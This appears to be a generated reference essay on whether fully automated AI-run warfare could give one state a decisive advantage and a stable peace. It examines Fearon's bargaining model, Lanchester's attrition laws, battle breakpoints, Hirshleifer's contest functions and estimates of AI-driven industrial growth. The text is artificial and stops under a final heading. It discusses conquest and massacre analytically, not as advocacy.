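# Decisive advantage in fully automated war, and whether such a war can end in a stable peace

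## Decisive advantage, automated forces and how wars end

A decisive advantage is a military lead large enough for a state to defeat a rival completely while suffering only losses it will accept. States have long looked for weapons that would give them one. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now think the first state to build very capable AI might gain such an advantage. This is easiest to picture in a war fought entirely by machines, where the better force destroys the other and the people of the losing country must surrender or die.

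Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Automated battle turns small leads into total ones.
2. The state with the lead will use it.
3. Once its machines are gone, the loser's population is defenceless.
4. The victor can dictate whatever follows, including slaughter.

Parts of this argument have already been published. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, wrote that states with artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "will wield complete dominance" over states without it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes this line as the assumption behind calls to race for the technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the leader could forcibly stop every rival AI programme, through threats or war. The second premise needs the stronger claim that the leader would do so. The closest statement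 of the fourth premise is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which describes a "strategic monopoly" on power that would let one state decide its rivals' fate.

War without human combatants has never happened, as the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019) notes in *Blood and robots*, so every claim about it is inferred from other wars or from theory. One premise can also fail while the others hold. A small lead might give one side total dominance in battle but be worthless against a country with nuclear missiles, or a victor might be able to slaughter the defeated but have no reason to. The sections below therefore examine each premise in turn.

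### What a fully automated force is

In a fully automated force, machines find, choose and attack targets, and handle supply and coordination. No people take part in the fighting, though they may still decide what the war is for. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that humans in such a war might be like a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general guidance but cannot step into the play.

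Remotely piloted drones, unlike fully automated weapons, still depend on human pilots. The pilot of an aircraft like the American MQ-9 Reaper is away from the battlefield, but he still picks the target, needs training, and can be killed by an enemy who finds him. The need for pilots also limits how many drones a force can operate. Scharre estimates that 10,000 drones of this kind need about 10,000 operators.

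Weapons with some autonomous functions fall between the two. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has switched it on. Countries have had narrow versions since at least the 1980s, in air and missile defences with an automated mode for attacks that arrive too fast for a crew to answer. But a warship with such a system still has sailors running everything else.

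No one has yet built a fully automated force. Most drones over Ukraine were still remotely controlled when Scharre spoke, and he expected large-scale machine-run war to take several decades, mainly because armed forces are slow to change how they fight, though he added that the pace of AI progress keeps surprising him. He also doubts that forces will ever do entirely without people near the front. Secure long-range communication is difficult in war, so some people will probably have to stay close enough to direct the machines. The fully automated force is best treated as a limiting case, useful because it removes the things that have usually slowed or stopped armies: fear, exhaustion, deaths, and soldiers who decide to stop fighting.

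### Winning a battle, disabling a state, dominating the world

The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). Later writers have set different thresholds. *Scenarios and branch points* requires effective countermeasures to every possible move by an opponent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the phrase for the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. *The Manhattan Trap* uses "decisive military advantage" for a lead over other states, without specifying whether that lead is permanent.

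These definitions mix up three different achievements. Winning a battle means destroying or driving off an armed force. Disabling a state means bringing it to a military decision, the point at which it can no longer resist by force, whether or not it agrees to any terms. Dominating the world means disabling every other state, or being plainly able to, and then keeping that position. A state can suffer major defeats in battle without being disabled. The Soviet Union lost much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, but went on to win the war.

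That example comes from the comments under *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book by KatjaGrace (2014). One commenter proposed that the United States had a decisive strategic advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb. Another answered that the Soviet Union, having survived the German invasion, would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities. The group also split over whether a few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires through better technology or through smallpox, hostages and a great many local allies. The thread doesn't settle the history, but it shows how hard it is to say who had such an advantage even when the outcome is known.

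From here on, "decisive advantage" has the middle meaning, which is enough of an advantage to defeat a given rival completely with acceptable losses. The limit on losses is the most important part of this definition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, and one reason is that the rival may be able to retaliate. Suppose a state could wipe out its rival's machine army in an afternoon, but the rival had a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. The state would not have a decisive advantage unless it was prepared to lose its cities. *The Manhattan Trap* treats this as a condition that superintelligence would have to meet by undermining a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

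The first premise describes a winner-take-all contest, in which a small difference in strength produces a total difference in outcome. An election under first-past-the-post is an example. Whether a battle between machines would also be winner-take-all depends on how losses build up during the fighting.

### Taking and persuading

A state that has won can get what it wants by conquest or coercion. Conquest is taking something by force without needing the owner's consent. Coercion is using harm, or the threat of it, to make an opponent consent. Gartzke explains the difference with a mugging. A mugger who demands money is using coercion, even if he hurts the victim, because the victim still decides whether to hand it over. If the mugger knocks the victim out and goes through his pockets, he has switched to conquest.

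Conquest works for taking land, mines and factories. It can also work on people, and Gartzke notes that an invader can acquire land without its population by evicting or murdering the inhabitants. It works badly for changing policies and beliefs, because a government that wants its neighbour to change an alliance, or to give up a weapons programme and not restart it, usually needs somebody on the other side to go along with that.

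Much of the talk about AI and national power concerns coercion, although it often sounds like conquest. In *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, a late 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host Nathan Labenz described the plan he heard from people in the field, which was to get so far ahead of China that it must see it would lose a war, and then offer it a deal it cannot refuse. He complained that nobody had specified the deal, and it was unclear even whether the Chinese government was supposed to survive it. Such a plan requires the rival's agreement, whereas the fourth premise, at least in its worst form of a massacre, does not.

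The third premise, defencelessness, therefore matters more against a conqueror than against a coercer. People with no weapons cannot stop a machine army from taking a port, but they can still refuse to run it. How long they refuse depends on their resolve, which is how much a side will endure for what is in dispute, and a side can keep its resolve after losing its last drone. Unconditional surrender, in which the loser capitulates without any promises about its treatment, combines coercion and conquest, because the loser agrees to let the victor act without its consent from then on.

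### Why fight at all?

If both sides can see who would win, it is strange that they fight. The war will end in some division of whatever they are fighting over, and they could agree on that division now without losing soldiers or machines. The modern treatment of this puzzle is the bargaining model in political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which treats war as a costly lottery.

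Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a province worth 100 to each. If they fight, A wins the whole province with probability 0.7, and otherwise B does. Each side loses 15 by fighting, whoever wins. The expected value of war is therefore 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55 for A and 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15 for B. A does better with any settlement that gives it more than 55, and B does better with any that gives A less than 85, since B then keeps more than 15. Both sides therefore do better than war with any split that gives A between 55 and 85.

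That set of settlements is the bargaining range. In general, if the stake is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, here 30, which is the value that war would destroy and that the two sides could share by settling.

The result needs only three assumptions. The first is that there is some true probability of victory, even if the parties disagree about it. The second is that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. The third is that the stake is divisible or one side can pay the other for it. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what is at stake, so a country that cares enormously about the outcome has a low *c*, which is the same thing as high resolve, even if the war would do it terrible damage.

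Suppose instead that A has a decisive advantage and is certain to win. War is then worth 85 to A and −15 to B, so B would give up the whole province rather than fight. A, however, would let B keep up to 15 to avoid a war. In this model the weaker side can keep at most what a war would cost the stronger side, so a decisive advantage produces a lopsided settlement without a battle. If automation cut A's cost of war from 15 to 3, B could hope to keep at most 3.

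So a total lead does not by itself explain a war, let alone a slaughter. Something has to stop the two sides from finding a deal or trusting it, and Fearon finds two convincing explanations for how that could happen.

The first is private information. States know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals do not. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts its own chances at 0.6. A will hold out for 65 and B for 45, but there are only 100 to divide. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and sometimes to hide it to protect a plan of attack. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. It could not persuade Russia by announcing this, because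 the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

Software may make relative strength harder to judge. Scharre points out that analysts can count tanks and aircraft, but they have no obvious way to tell which side has the better swarming algorithm without fighting. In a winner-take-all battle, a small mistake about who is ahead leads to a completely wrong prediction of the outcome, so two states could each be nearly certain of total victory even if their estimates of relative strength differed only slightly.

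Fearon also gives a reason why some technologies might instead make war rarer. They make total victory and total defeat both more likely, and stalemate less likely. If leaders care most about survival, such a technology makes war a worse gamble for everyone, which widens the bargaining range. This works only as long as leaders are unsure of the result, so it would not restrain a government that was confident it had the lead.

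The second candidate is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would like fails because one of them could later gain by breaking it. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than shoot it out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff. To see how this can close the range, take the same numbers, but suppose A wins with probability 0.9 if it strikes first and only 0.5 if B does. A surprise attack is worth 75 to A, so A must get at least 75 to refrain from attacking. A surprise attack is worth 35 to B, so B must get at least 35, which leaves at most 65 for A. No split satisfies both conditions. Both sides still prefer some settlements to war, such as 70 for A and 30 for B, but none of these can hold. Fearon thinks such an extreme case is rare, and expects first-strike advantages to do harm mostly by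 narrowing the range, which makes other problems harder to solve.

The same problem can arise without a surprise attack if the balance of power shifts over time. In the first version of the example, suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.7 this year and will be 1 next year, because its machines are improving faster. A could promise to leave B 20 permanently, which both would prefer to fighting now. But next year a war would be worth 85 to A, more than the 80 it has under the deal, so A could threaten to fight and B would have to give way. B can foresee this and may fight while it still has a chance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars before, but it also gives reasons to doubt that nuclear powers would do so over AI.

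People sometimes add a third cause, a stake that cannot be divided, such as a throne or a holy city. Fearon thinks side payments can usually overcome this problem. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that such cases are commitment problems.

### When the outcome is stable

When a war starts because the two sides disagree about who is stronger, fighting can settle the disagreement, since each battle is evidence of their relative strength. Gartzke observes that few wars continue until a military decision, because the combatants foresee the outcome and make a deal first. Commitment problems are harder to resolve. They end if the war leaves neither side likely to gain power relative to the other, or if one side can no longer resist.

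An end to the fighting may be only a pause. A stable outcome is an end to the war that no party has both the ability and a reason to overturn. An outcome can be stable because the parties that could restart the war are content enough not to, or because the discontented parties are unable to.

There are four main candidates for a stable end to such a war. A stalemate is stable while neither side expects to break it, so a single advance in software might be enough to end it. A negotiated settlement is stable while it stays inside the bargaining range, the set of terms both sides prefer to fighting. For example, a split that gives side A 70 percent of what is in dispute is safe when A would win a war with probability 0.7, but it won't hold once A is certain to win. Rule by the victor can last without the loser's approval, as long as the loser remains unable to resist and the victor wants to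 govern. Gartzke gives the example of Israel, which could have conquered its warring neighbours but would then have had to govern large Arab populations. It kept its aims limited, and its enemies survived to fight again. Destruction of the loser removes one party to the conflict, but the victor still has to deal with how other states react.

A stable outcome is not necessarily a good one. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime", which would be stable by definition. The outcome of a massacre would also be stable if there were no survivors to take revenge and no other state willing or able to punish it.

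## Whether a small edge becomes a total victory in battle

The argument's first premise is that automated battle turns a small lead into a total victory. The mathematical case for this dates to 1916, when the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for the rate at which two forces destroy each other. In his best-known version, a modest lead in numbers is enough for the larger force to wipe out the smaller one.

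Suppose sides A and B have *A* and *B* machines left at a given moment. Any machine can see and hit any enemy machine, and it turns to a new target as soon as it destroys one. Each side's losses per minute then depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it and how good they are:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

The constant *a* is the number of enemy machines that one of A's machines destroys per minute, and *b* is the same figure for B's. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves d*A*/d*B* = *bB*/*aA*, which rearranges to *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*. Integrating from the start of the battle, when the forces numbered *A*<sub>0</sub> and *B*<sub>0</sub>, gives Lanchester's square law:

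*a*(*A*<sub>0</sub>² − *A*²) = *b*(*B*<sub>0</sub>² − *B*²)

A side's fighting strength under this law is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. If 1,000 machines fight 800 of equal quality until the smaller force is destroyed, the larger force has the square root of 1,000² − 800² left, which is 600. The gap widens during the battle because every machine the smaller side loses reduces its fire. The larger side then loses machines more slowly, and the smaller side suffers a growing share of the losses.

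Quality counts for less than numbers because the formula squares numbers but not quality. The force of 800 would need machines 56 percent better than the enemy's to fight to a draw. A force half the size of its enemy's would need machines four times as good. So a state with somewhat better AI and far fewer machines would lose, unless the AI did something more useful than improve each machine's aim.

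Under the square law, a side with even a tiny lead can destroy its enemy completely, but it loses most of its own force doing so. If 1,000 machines fight 990, all 990 are destroyed and the winner has 141 left, which is almost no army to face anyone else. To win while losing only a tenth of its force, a side would need about 2.3 machines for every one of the enemy's. A decisive advantage means complete victory with acceptable losses, so the lead it requires depends heavily on how many machines the winner can accept losing.

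### When numbers multiply and when they only add

The square law depends on every machine being able to join the fight and find a target. Lanchester had a second law for battles where this fails. One such case is a series of duels, as in a narrow pass where extra fighters have to wait their turn. Another is fire at an area where the enemy is hidden, because the number of hits then depends on how many targets are in the area as well as on how many guns are firing. Each side's losses are then proportional to *A* multiplied by *B*, and the same steps produce the linear law:

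*a*(*A*<sub>0</sub> − *A*) = *b*(*B*<sub>0</sub> − *B*)

In the linear version, 1,000 machines still beat 800, but only 200 of them survive. Quality and numbers count equally, so the smaller side could draw with machines that are 25 percent better.

It isn't obvious which law a war between machines would follow. Long-range sensors and shared targeting data make the square law more likely, since they let distant machines fire at the same enemy. Drones that destroy themselves on impact make it less likely. If each interceptor brings down one enemy drone by ramming it, 800 drones can remove 800 from a fleet of 1,000, leaving 200 however well the larger fleet coordinates.

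Coordination matters a great deal in the square-law case. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that 10,000 drones looking for targets separately are very different from 10,000 working together. A swarm could attack from several directions at once and repair its own communications network. Armies are split into squads, platoons and companies largely because no human commander can give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually, and a swarm might not need those layers.

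Suppose the force of 800 catches the force of 1,000 split into two halves that cannot help each other. It beats the first 500 with 624 machines left, then the second 500 with 374 left. The smaller army has destroyed the larger one with machines of the same quality. A lead in the software that decides where machines go could therefore outweigh a lead in the number of machines, and the software lead would be harder for either side to see in advance.

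### Where the losing side stops

In the battles described so far, the losing side fights to its last machine, which human armies almost never do. A force's breakpoint is the level of losses at which it stops fighting, well before it is destroyed. Designers of wargames and combat simulations have long used breakpoints to decide when a battle is over.

If the smaller side in the earlier square-law example of 1,000 machines against 800 quits after losing 30 percent, it leaves with 560 machines, and the larger side has about 821. That is a defeat, but hardly a catastrophe. If the battle continued to the end, the larger side would lose another 221 machines and the smaller side would lose its remaining 560. In a battle that would take an hour to finish, the smaller side would reach 30 percent losses after about 14 minutes.

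The 30 percent is only an illustration, because no such fixed number appears in the historical record. Robert Helmbold tested the idea in *Decision in Battle* (1971), written at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the US Air Force. He started with three assumptions common in combat models. The first is that each side gives up when its casualties reach a threshold drawn at random from some distribution. The second is that these distributions are the same for all battles. The third is that the share of its force one side has lost determines, by a fixed relation, the share the other has lost.

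If all three assumptions were true, the battles that attackers won and the battles that defenders won would show the same relation. Helmbold checked this against 1,080 battles from 1618 to 1905. When attackers won, defenders lost roughly twice the share that attackers did, and when defenders won, the ratio was reversed. No single fixed relation can produce both results. This is evidence against the three assumptions together, and the fixed relation looks the least plausible of them, so a looser kind of breakpoint might still hold. Still, Helmbold concluded that simulations that depend on breakpoints were suspect.

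Dorothy Clark had already reached a similar view in a 1954 study of infantry battalions, calling the idea that a unit stops being effective at a specific casualty percentage "a gross oversimplification". Helmbold reproduces thirty cases from her study in which a battalion's attack broke down. Losses among enlisted men over three days ranged from 3 to 33 percent, with a median of about 14 percent. Helmbold lists other factors that analysts thought might matter, including training, morale, leadership, supplies, communications and how quickly losses occurred.

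The records show that most armies quit early. Open battles are those where both sides could withdraw in good order. In half of the open battles from 1618 to 1905, even the side that suffered more lost under 12.5 percent of its force, and in 90 percent it lost under a third. If the smaller army in the example gave up after losing 12.5 percent, it would leave with 700 machines against 922. Armies may have broken even earlier than the totals suggest, because routs sometimes turned into massacres and some recorded losses came after one side had given up.

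Near-total destruction did happen in battles where the defenders could not retreat. Helmbold also used a separate collection of 346 battles. In 13 of these, one side lost more than half its force, and that side was always the defender. In seven of the 13, the Alamo and six battles for Pacific islands in the Second World War, the defenders lost over 80 percent of their force. Helmbold describes annihilation as "quite rare" unless retreat is impossible, and notes that even trapped defenders normally surrender before the last man is killed.

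Automated forces could resemble those island garrisons. A machine has no fear of dying, and a cheap attack drone may lack the range to return. If such a force keeps fighting after soldiers would have quit, a modest defeat can turn into annihilation. Direct evidence about fearless fighters is very thin. Defense and Freedom's *breakpoints in land battles* (2016), a blog post, claims in passing that simulated combat tends to have much higher casualties and stiffer defences when the participants don't fear for their lives, which is consistent with this reasoning.

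### Putting luck back in

Lanchester's laws also leave no room for chance, so the stronger side always wins. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, examined a more flexible formula, which another economist, Gordon Tullock, had introduced to study competition for political favours. If two sides commit forces *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub>, the first side's success is

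*p* = *F*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*F*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *F*<sub>2</sub><sup>*m*</sup>)

Here *p* can be either a side's probability of winning everything or its share of the prize. The exponent *m* measures decisiveness, which is how strongly an advantage in forces turns into an advantage in results. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, Hirshleifer (2000) describes decisiveness as a crucial determinant of the outcome. The table gives *p* for the stronger side.

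| Advantage in forces | *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 1.25 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

A side with a 25 percent lead wins slightly more than half the time when *m* is 1 and nine times in ten when *m* is 10. A side with a 5 percent lead could still easily lose when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the formula approaches Lanchester's result, in which the larger force is certain to win. The first premise therefore amounts to claiming that automation would make *m* very high.

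Hirshleifer expected the formula based on the ratio of the two forces to suit near-ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. Where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, or the victor gets tired and distracted, he preferred a formula based on the difference between the forces. Under that formula, a side that commits no forces can still keep part of the prize, almost 7 percent in one of his numerical examples.

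Automation would change some of these conditions but not others. Machines don't get tired, although they break down and run out of fuel. Better sensors would improve information, at least until the enemy jammed or deceived them. Mountains, cities, tunnels and the deep sea would still be good places to hide.

In *Anarchy*, a survey of economic models of conflict, Skaperdas (2005) suggests that *m* was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe, and that this affected the size of states. The comparison is an illustration, not a measurement. Nobody has estimated *m* for armies of machines, because there are no battles between such armies to estimate it from.

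High decisiveness would affect states even before they fought. In the model Skaperdas sets out, states divide their resources between arms and useful goods, and a higher *m* always means more arms. Two identical states each spend a share of *m*/(*m* + 1) on arms, which is half their resources when *m* is 1 and ten elevenths when *m* is 10.

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asks when rivals can coexist with no authority above them, each holding resources that the others could seize. He finds that this balance lasts only if returns to fighting effort diminish strongly, which means *m* must be low enough, and each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

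With strongly diminishing returns, the larger power gains less from each additional unit of force, and a smaller rival can keep enough to go on fighting. Without them, further effort can bring such large gains that the balance between rivals breaks down, and a hierarchy may replace it. In the 1989 version of the formula, returns diminish at every level of effort only if *m* is 1 or less, and of the three values in the table, only *m* = 1 is that low. The two conditions are also connected, because a very decisive technology pushes rivals to spend so much on arms that one of them might fall below the income it needs.

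### How real battles compare

Lanchester's laws fit most recorded battles poorly. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) fitted them to daily data from two Second World War battles, Kursk and the Ardennes. None of the standard laws fit particularly well, and none consistently beat the others. In J. H. Engel's better-known 1954 study of Iwo Jima, the square law closely matched the daily number of American troops. But the defenders of Iwo Jima, one of the islands on Helmbold's list, had no way out and fought almost to the last man, and the equations ought to work best for that kind of battle.

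Other analysts have kept Lanchester's approach but changed the formula. Hartley and Kruse's *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model* (1989) argues from historical data for a mixture of laws. Helmbold's *Air Battles and Ground Battles* (1971) reports that in land battles the initial ratio of forces is related to the rates at which each side's fighters inflict losses, and that the same relation appears in the Battle of Britain, an air campaign. The simple square law has no such relation because it assumes that a fighter's effectiveness does not depend on the ratio of forces. Helmbold thought the pattern might hold for all combat, though a single air campaign is weak evidence for that.

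Some evidence supports the weaker idea that results change quickly when forces are nearly equal. Hirshleifer cites work by the military historian Trevor Dupuy on Allied and German forces in the Second World War. In Dupuy's curves, the return on additional strength rises until the two sides are close to equal, then falls. The turning point is slightly away from exact equality, which Dupuy attributed to German units being more effective man for man. This is consistent with small leads mattering a good deal, but it falls well short of showing that a small lead guarantees annihilation.

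Terrain is one reason the simple equations fail. Suppose 1,000 machines must cross a strait and can land only 200 at a time, while all 800 defenders can fire at each group as it arrives. Under the square law, the defenders destroy all five groups and have 663 machines left, even though the attacker started with more. Defenders can also spread out and hide, which forces the attacker to search for them or bombard whole areas and moves the battle towards the linear law.

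Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argues in *Military Power* (2004) that force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons, explains the results of modern land battles better than numbers or technology alone. Since 1918, he says, competent armies have survived modern firepower by using cover and concealment, spreading out, moving in small groups and suppressing enemy fire while they move. Defenders also arrange their forces in depth and hold back reserves, so an attacker who breaks through the first line runs into another one. In July 1944 a deep German defence stopped a British attack near Caen, even though the British had far more tanks and controlled the air.

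Biddle argues that better weapons do much more damage to an army that exposes itself than to one that hides and disperses well. He attributes the one-sided victory over Iraq in 1991 to serious mistakes by Iraqi troops and advanced American weapons that made those mistakes fatal. A machine army could lose just as badly if its software repeated one tactical error across thousands of machines.

On the other hand, Biddle's methods are hard for human armies because they require long training and junior leaders who can act without orders. Software that could do these things would be easy to copy between machines. If both sides had it, both armies might be very hard to destroy. The mostly static front in Ukraine suggests that large numbers of drones don't automatically make battles decisive. Scharre argues that in military revolutions generally, working out how to use a technology matters more than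 having it first or having the best version of it.

### Fear, orders and retreat

Kenneth Payne, a British scholar of strategy and AI, argues that removing the will to fight from the battlefield takes an advantage away from defenders. People tend to fight harder for their own homes than for somebody else's. Attacking also takes more courage, because soldiers have to leave cover and move towards people who are shooting at them. A machine has no home to protect, and it will cross open ground as readily as it will sit in a trench. If battles between machines depended only on numbers, software and supplies, a weaker side could no longer wear down a stronger attacker by caring more.

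The argument is plausible, but will is only one of the things that help a defender. Prepared positions, shorter supply lines and knowledge of the ground also help machines, and an attacker that has to move is still easier to find than a defender that can stay hidden. Scharre's views give further reason for doubt. He expects some people to remain near the front to direct the machines, and those people can be frightened or decide to leave. He also thinks human judgement will remain valuable, so he doesn't assume that the best force will be the one with the fewest humans.

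Fear isn't the usual reason an army stops fighting, which is another weakness in the argument that fearless machines would fight to annihilation. The Dupuy Institute's *Breakpoints in U.S. Army Doctrine* (2018) says that commanders usually choose when to shift between attack, defence and withdrawal, though enemy action sometimes forces them to. Adkins (1975), in *Analysis of unit breakpoints in land combat*, treats an infantry company's withdrawal as a rational decision by its commander. A commander can make the same decision for machines, or program them to withdraw after a certain level of losses.

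A force that retreats in time can still win later. Suppose the force of 800 withdraws with its 560 survivors and joins 400 new machines on the way, giving it 960 against the enemy's 821. If the two sides fight again under the square law, the force that retreated wins with 498 machines left. Had the original 800 fought to the end, the 400 new machines would have faced 600 enemies alone and been wiped out. Human units can also recover from a defeat. The Dupuy Institute's *What Is A Breakpoint?* (2018) describes battalions that reached a breakpoint and might be able to attack again within a few days.

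Machines might retreat better than soldiers. They wouldn't panic, throw away their weapons or block the roads, and some could stay behind as a sacrifice to cover the others. This would reduce the slaughter that has sometimes followed when human armies fled.

But a force can retreat only if the order reaches it and its machines have enough speed and fuel to escape pursuers that don't tire. An enemy who jams communications could leave the force fighting under its last instructions. The machines could be programmed to retreat on their own after a set amount of damage, but an enemy who discovered that threshold would know how much damage would make the whole force leave. Commanders may also wait too long to retreat, because with no soldiers' lives at stake they have less reason to give up a battle they still hope to win.

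How much time the weaker side would have to respond depends on the kind of battle. Scharre says AI won't remove the physical limits on moving missiles, aircraft and troops. He imagines a missile exchange that might be over within ten hours and leave one side with a dominant advantage, at least in that opening round. A small lead seems most likely to produce a lopsided result in such an exchange, because missiles in flight cannot retreat. A ground invasion would still take at least days, and perhaps a couple of weeks, which would give the weaker side time to pull back, hide its remaining machines and bring up any new ones its factories can build.

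## Whether an industrial or software lead becomes permanent

In the rematch above, 400 new machines let a beaten force come back and win. If the stronger side's factories had built 4,000 in the same period, the weaker side's retreat would only have delayed its defeat. Some writers expect automated industry to work like this on a much larger scale, so that a head start of a few months grows into a lead no rival can close.

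### How a head start compounds

Ordinary arms factories need workers, which a country cannot manufacture. If robots could build more robots, along with the factories and power plants they depend on, a state could use much of its output to expand production. Its forces would then double at regular intervals for as long as conditions allowed.

Suppose two states each start with *N* machines and double them every *T* months, but one starts *L* months before the other. After *t* months the leader has *N* × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> machines and the follower has *N* × 2<sup>(*t*−*L*)/*T*</sup>. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of their forces:

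*R* = 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup>

The table applies this to a six-month lead. It also shows what share of its force the leader would lose in destroying the follower's force, under Lanchester's square law and under his linear law.

| Time to double | Ratio of forces | Leader's losses, square law | Leader's losses, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 to 1 | 29% | 71% |
| 3 months | 4 to 1 | 3% | 25% |
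| 1 month | 64 to 1 | 0.01% | 1.6% |

The same six-month lead can therefore bring victory with heavy losses or with almost none. A leader willing to lose no more than a tenth of its force needs a head start of about 1.2 doublings under the square law and 3.3 under the linear law. If forces double every year, these head starts are 14 and 40 months.

The ratio of the leader's force to the follower's stops growing once the follower starts building. Suppose each side begins with 1,000 machines and doubles its force every three months. A leader with a six-month head start has 4,000 machines when the follower starts, and a year later it has 64,000 to the follower's 16,000. The gap has grown from 3,000 machines to 48,000, but the leader would lose the same share of its force in a battle as it would have a year earlier. In this simple model, the outcome of a battle depends on the ratio, so the leader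 gains nothing by waiting.

All this assumes that the two sides start at the same size, build machines of equal quality and devote the same share of output to weapons. It also assumes that neither runs out of anything, and that nobody interferes by bombing, sabotage or embargo. The most important assumption is that they grow at the same rate. A rival half the leader's size that doubled every nine months, while the leader doubled every twelve, would catch up in three years.

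### How fast machines could build machines

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argues that economic growth would be very fast after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he says a chip with roughly the computing power of a human brain sells for about $30,000, which a skilled worker paid $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. An AI that could do that worker's job around the clock would earn enough to buy a second chip in less than two weeks.

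Shulman accepts that rapid expansion would raise the price of chips, because chip factories normally spread the cost of their equipment over many years. Energy production is also slower to expand, since solar panels in the best locations take about eight months to return the energy used to make them. Shulman thinks better technology could cut the doubling time for energy to about a month, and he cites duckweed, which doubles in a couple of days, as proof that physics allows fast replication. However, duckweed doesn't need a semiconductor industry to reproduce. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that more complicated organisms generally take longer to double, Shulman agreed that this trend is real.

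Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates a slower rate from economic data. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder treats robots and chips as two more products, assumes they replace all human labour, and calculates how fast the whole system could copy itself using 2017 production methods. He finds that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Binder thinks the true rate would be higher because those methods were designed around human workers.

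Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. That would be a large advantage, but far smaller than in Shulman's scenario, where two years would bring 24 doublings. Growth would also start slowly, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, then two years to double again. During those first four years, a six-month lead would mean only about 9 percent more electricity.

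Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, as Binder acknowledges in his technical series *The AI industrial explosion*. Part of the disagreement is over how much AI will automate. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not. The compounding argument therefore depends on machines that can do physical work, and a country with excellent software but ordinary factories would not get the growth in the table.

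Full automation might not be necessary, though. Binder calculates that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That growth, more than four doublings, would be enough for a large military lead.

Raw materials seem unlikely to slow growth much, because mining makes up only about 1 percent of output in Binder's figures and even large increases in its cost would have little effect. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. One reader of his series objected that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. The reader conceded that people would use less as prices rose, but electronics need gold, so particular materials could be a bigger problem than the average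 for all mining implies.

### What a large lead would do in war

Shulman expects growth on this scale to change war completely. He imagines billions or trillions of insect-sized or mouse-sized drones, far too many for human operators, and thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. A war against a country one or two years behind "might be no contest", because the leader could disable its forces with few casualties on either side. He believes the leader could disable its nuclear weapons too, which would remove the main obstacle to a decisive advantage.

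His evidence from actual war is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says coalition forces with guided weapons achieved casualty ratios of hundreds or a thousand to one. Biddle attributes this partly to Iraqi mistakes, which weakens the evidence. A competent army with the same old equipment might have done much better.

A leader would also have to get its machines to the enemy. In the earlier example of a strait, only 200 attackers could land at a time against 800 defenders. Under the square law, the attacker would need 16 landings to destroy the defenders and would lose 3,200 machines. If it outnumbered the defenders 4 to 1, it would lose its whole army clearing one beach. At 64 to 1, it would lose about 6 percent. A large enough industrial lead can overcome geography, but a lead that looks overwhelming in a count of machines may be too small.

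### Faster growth and finite resources

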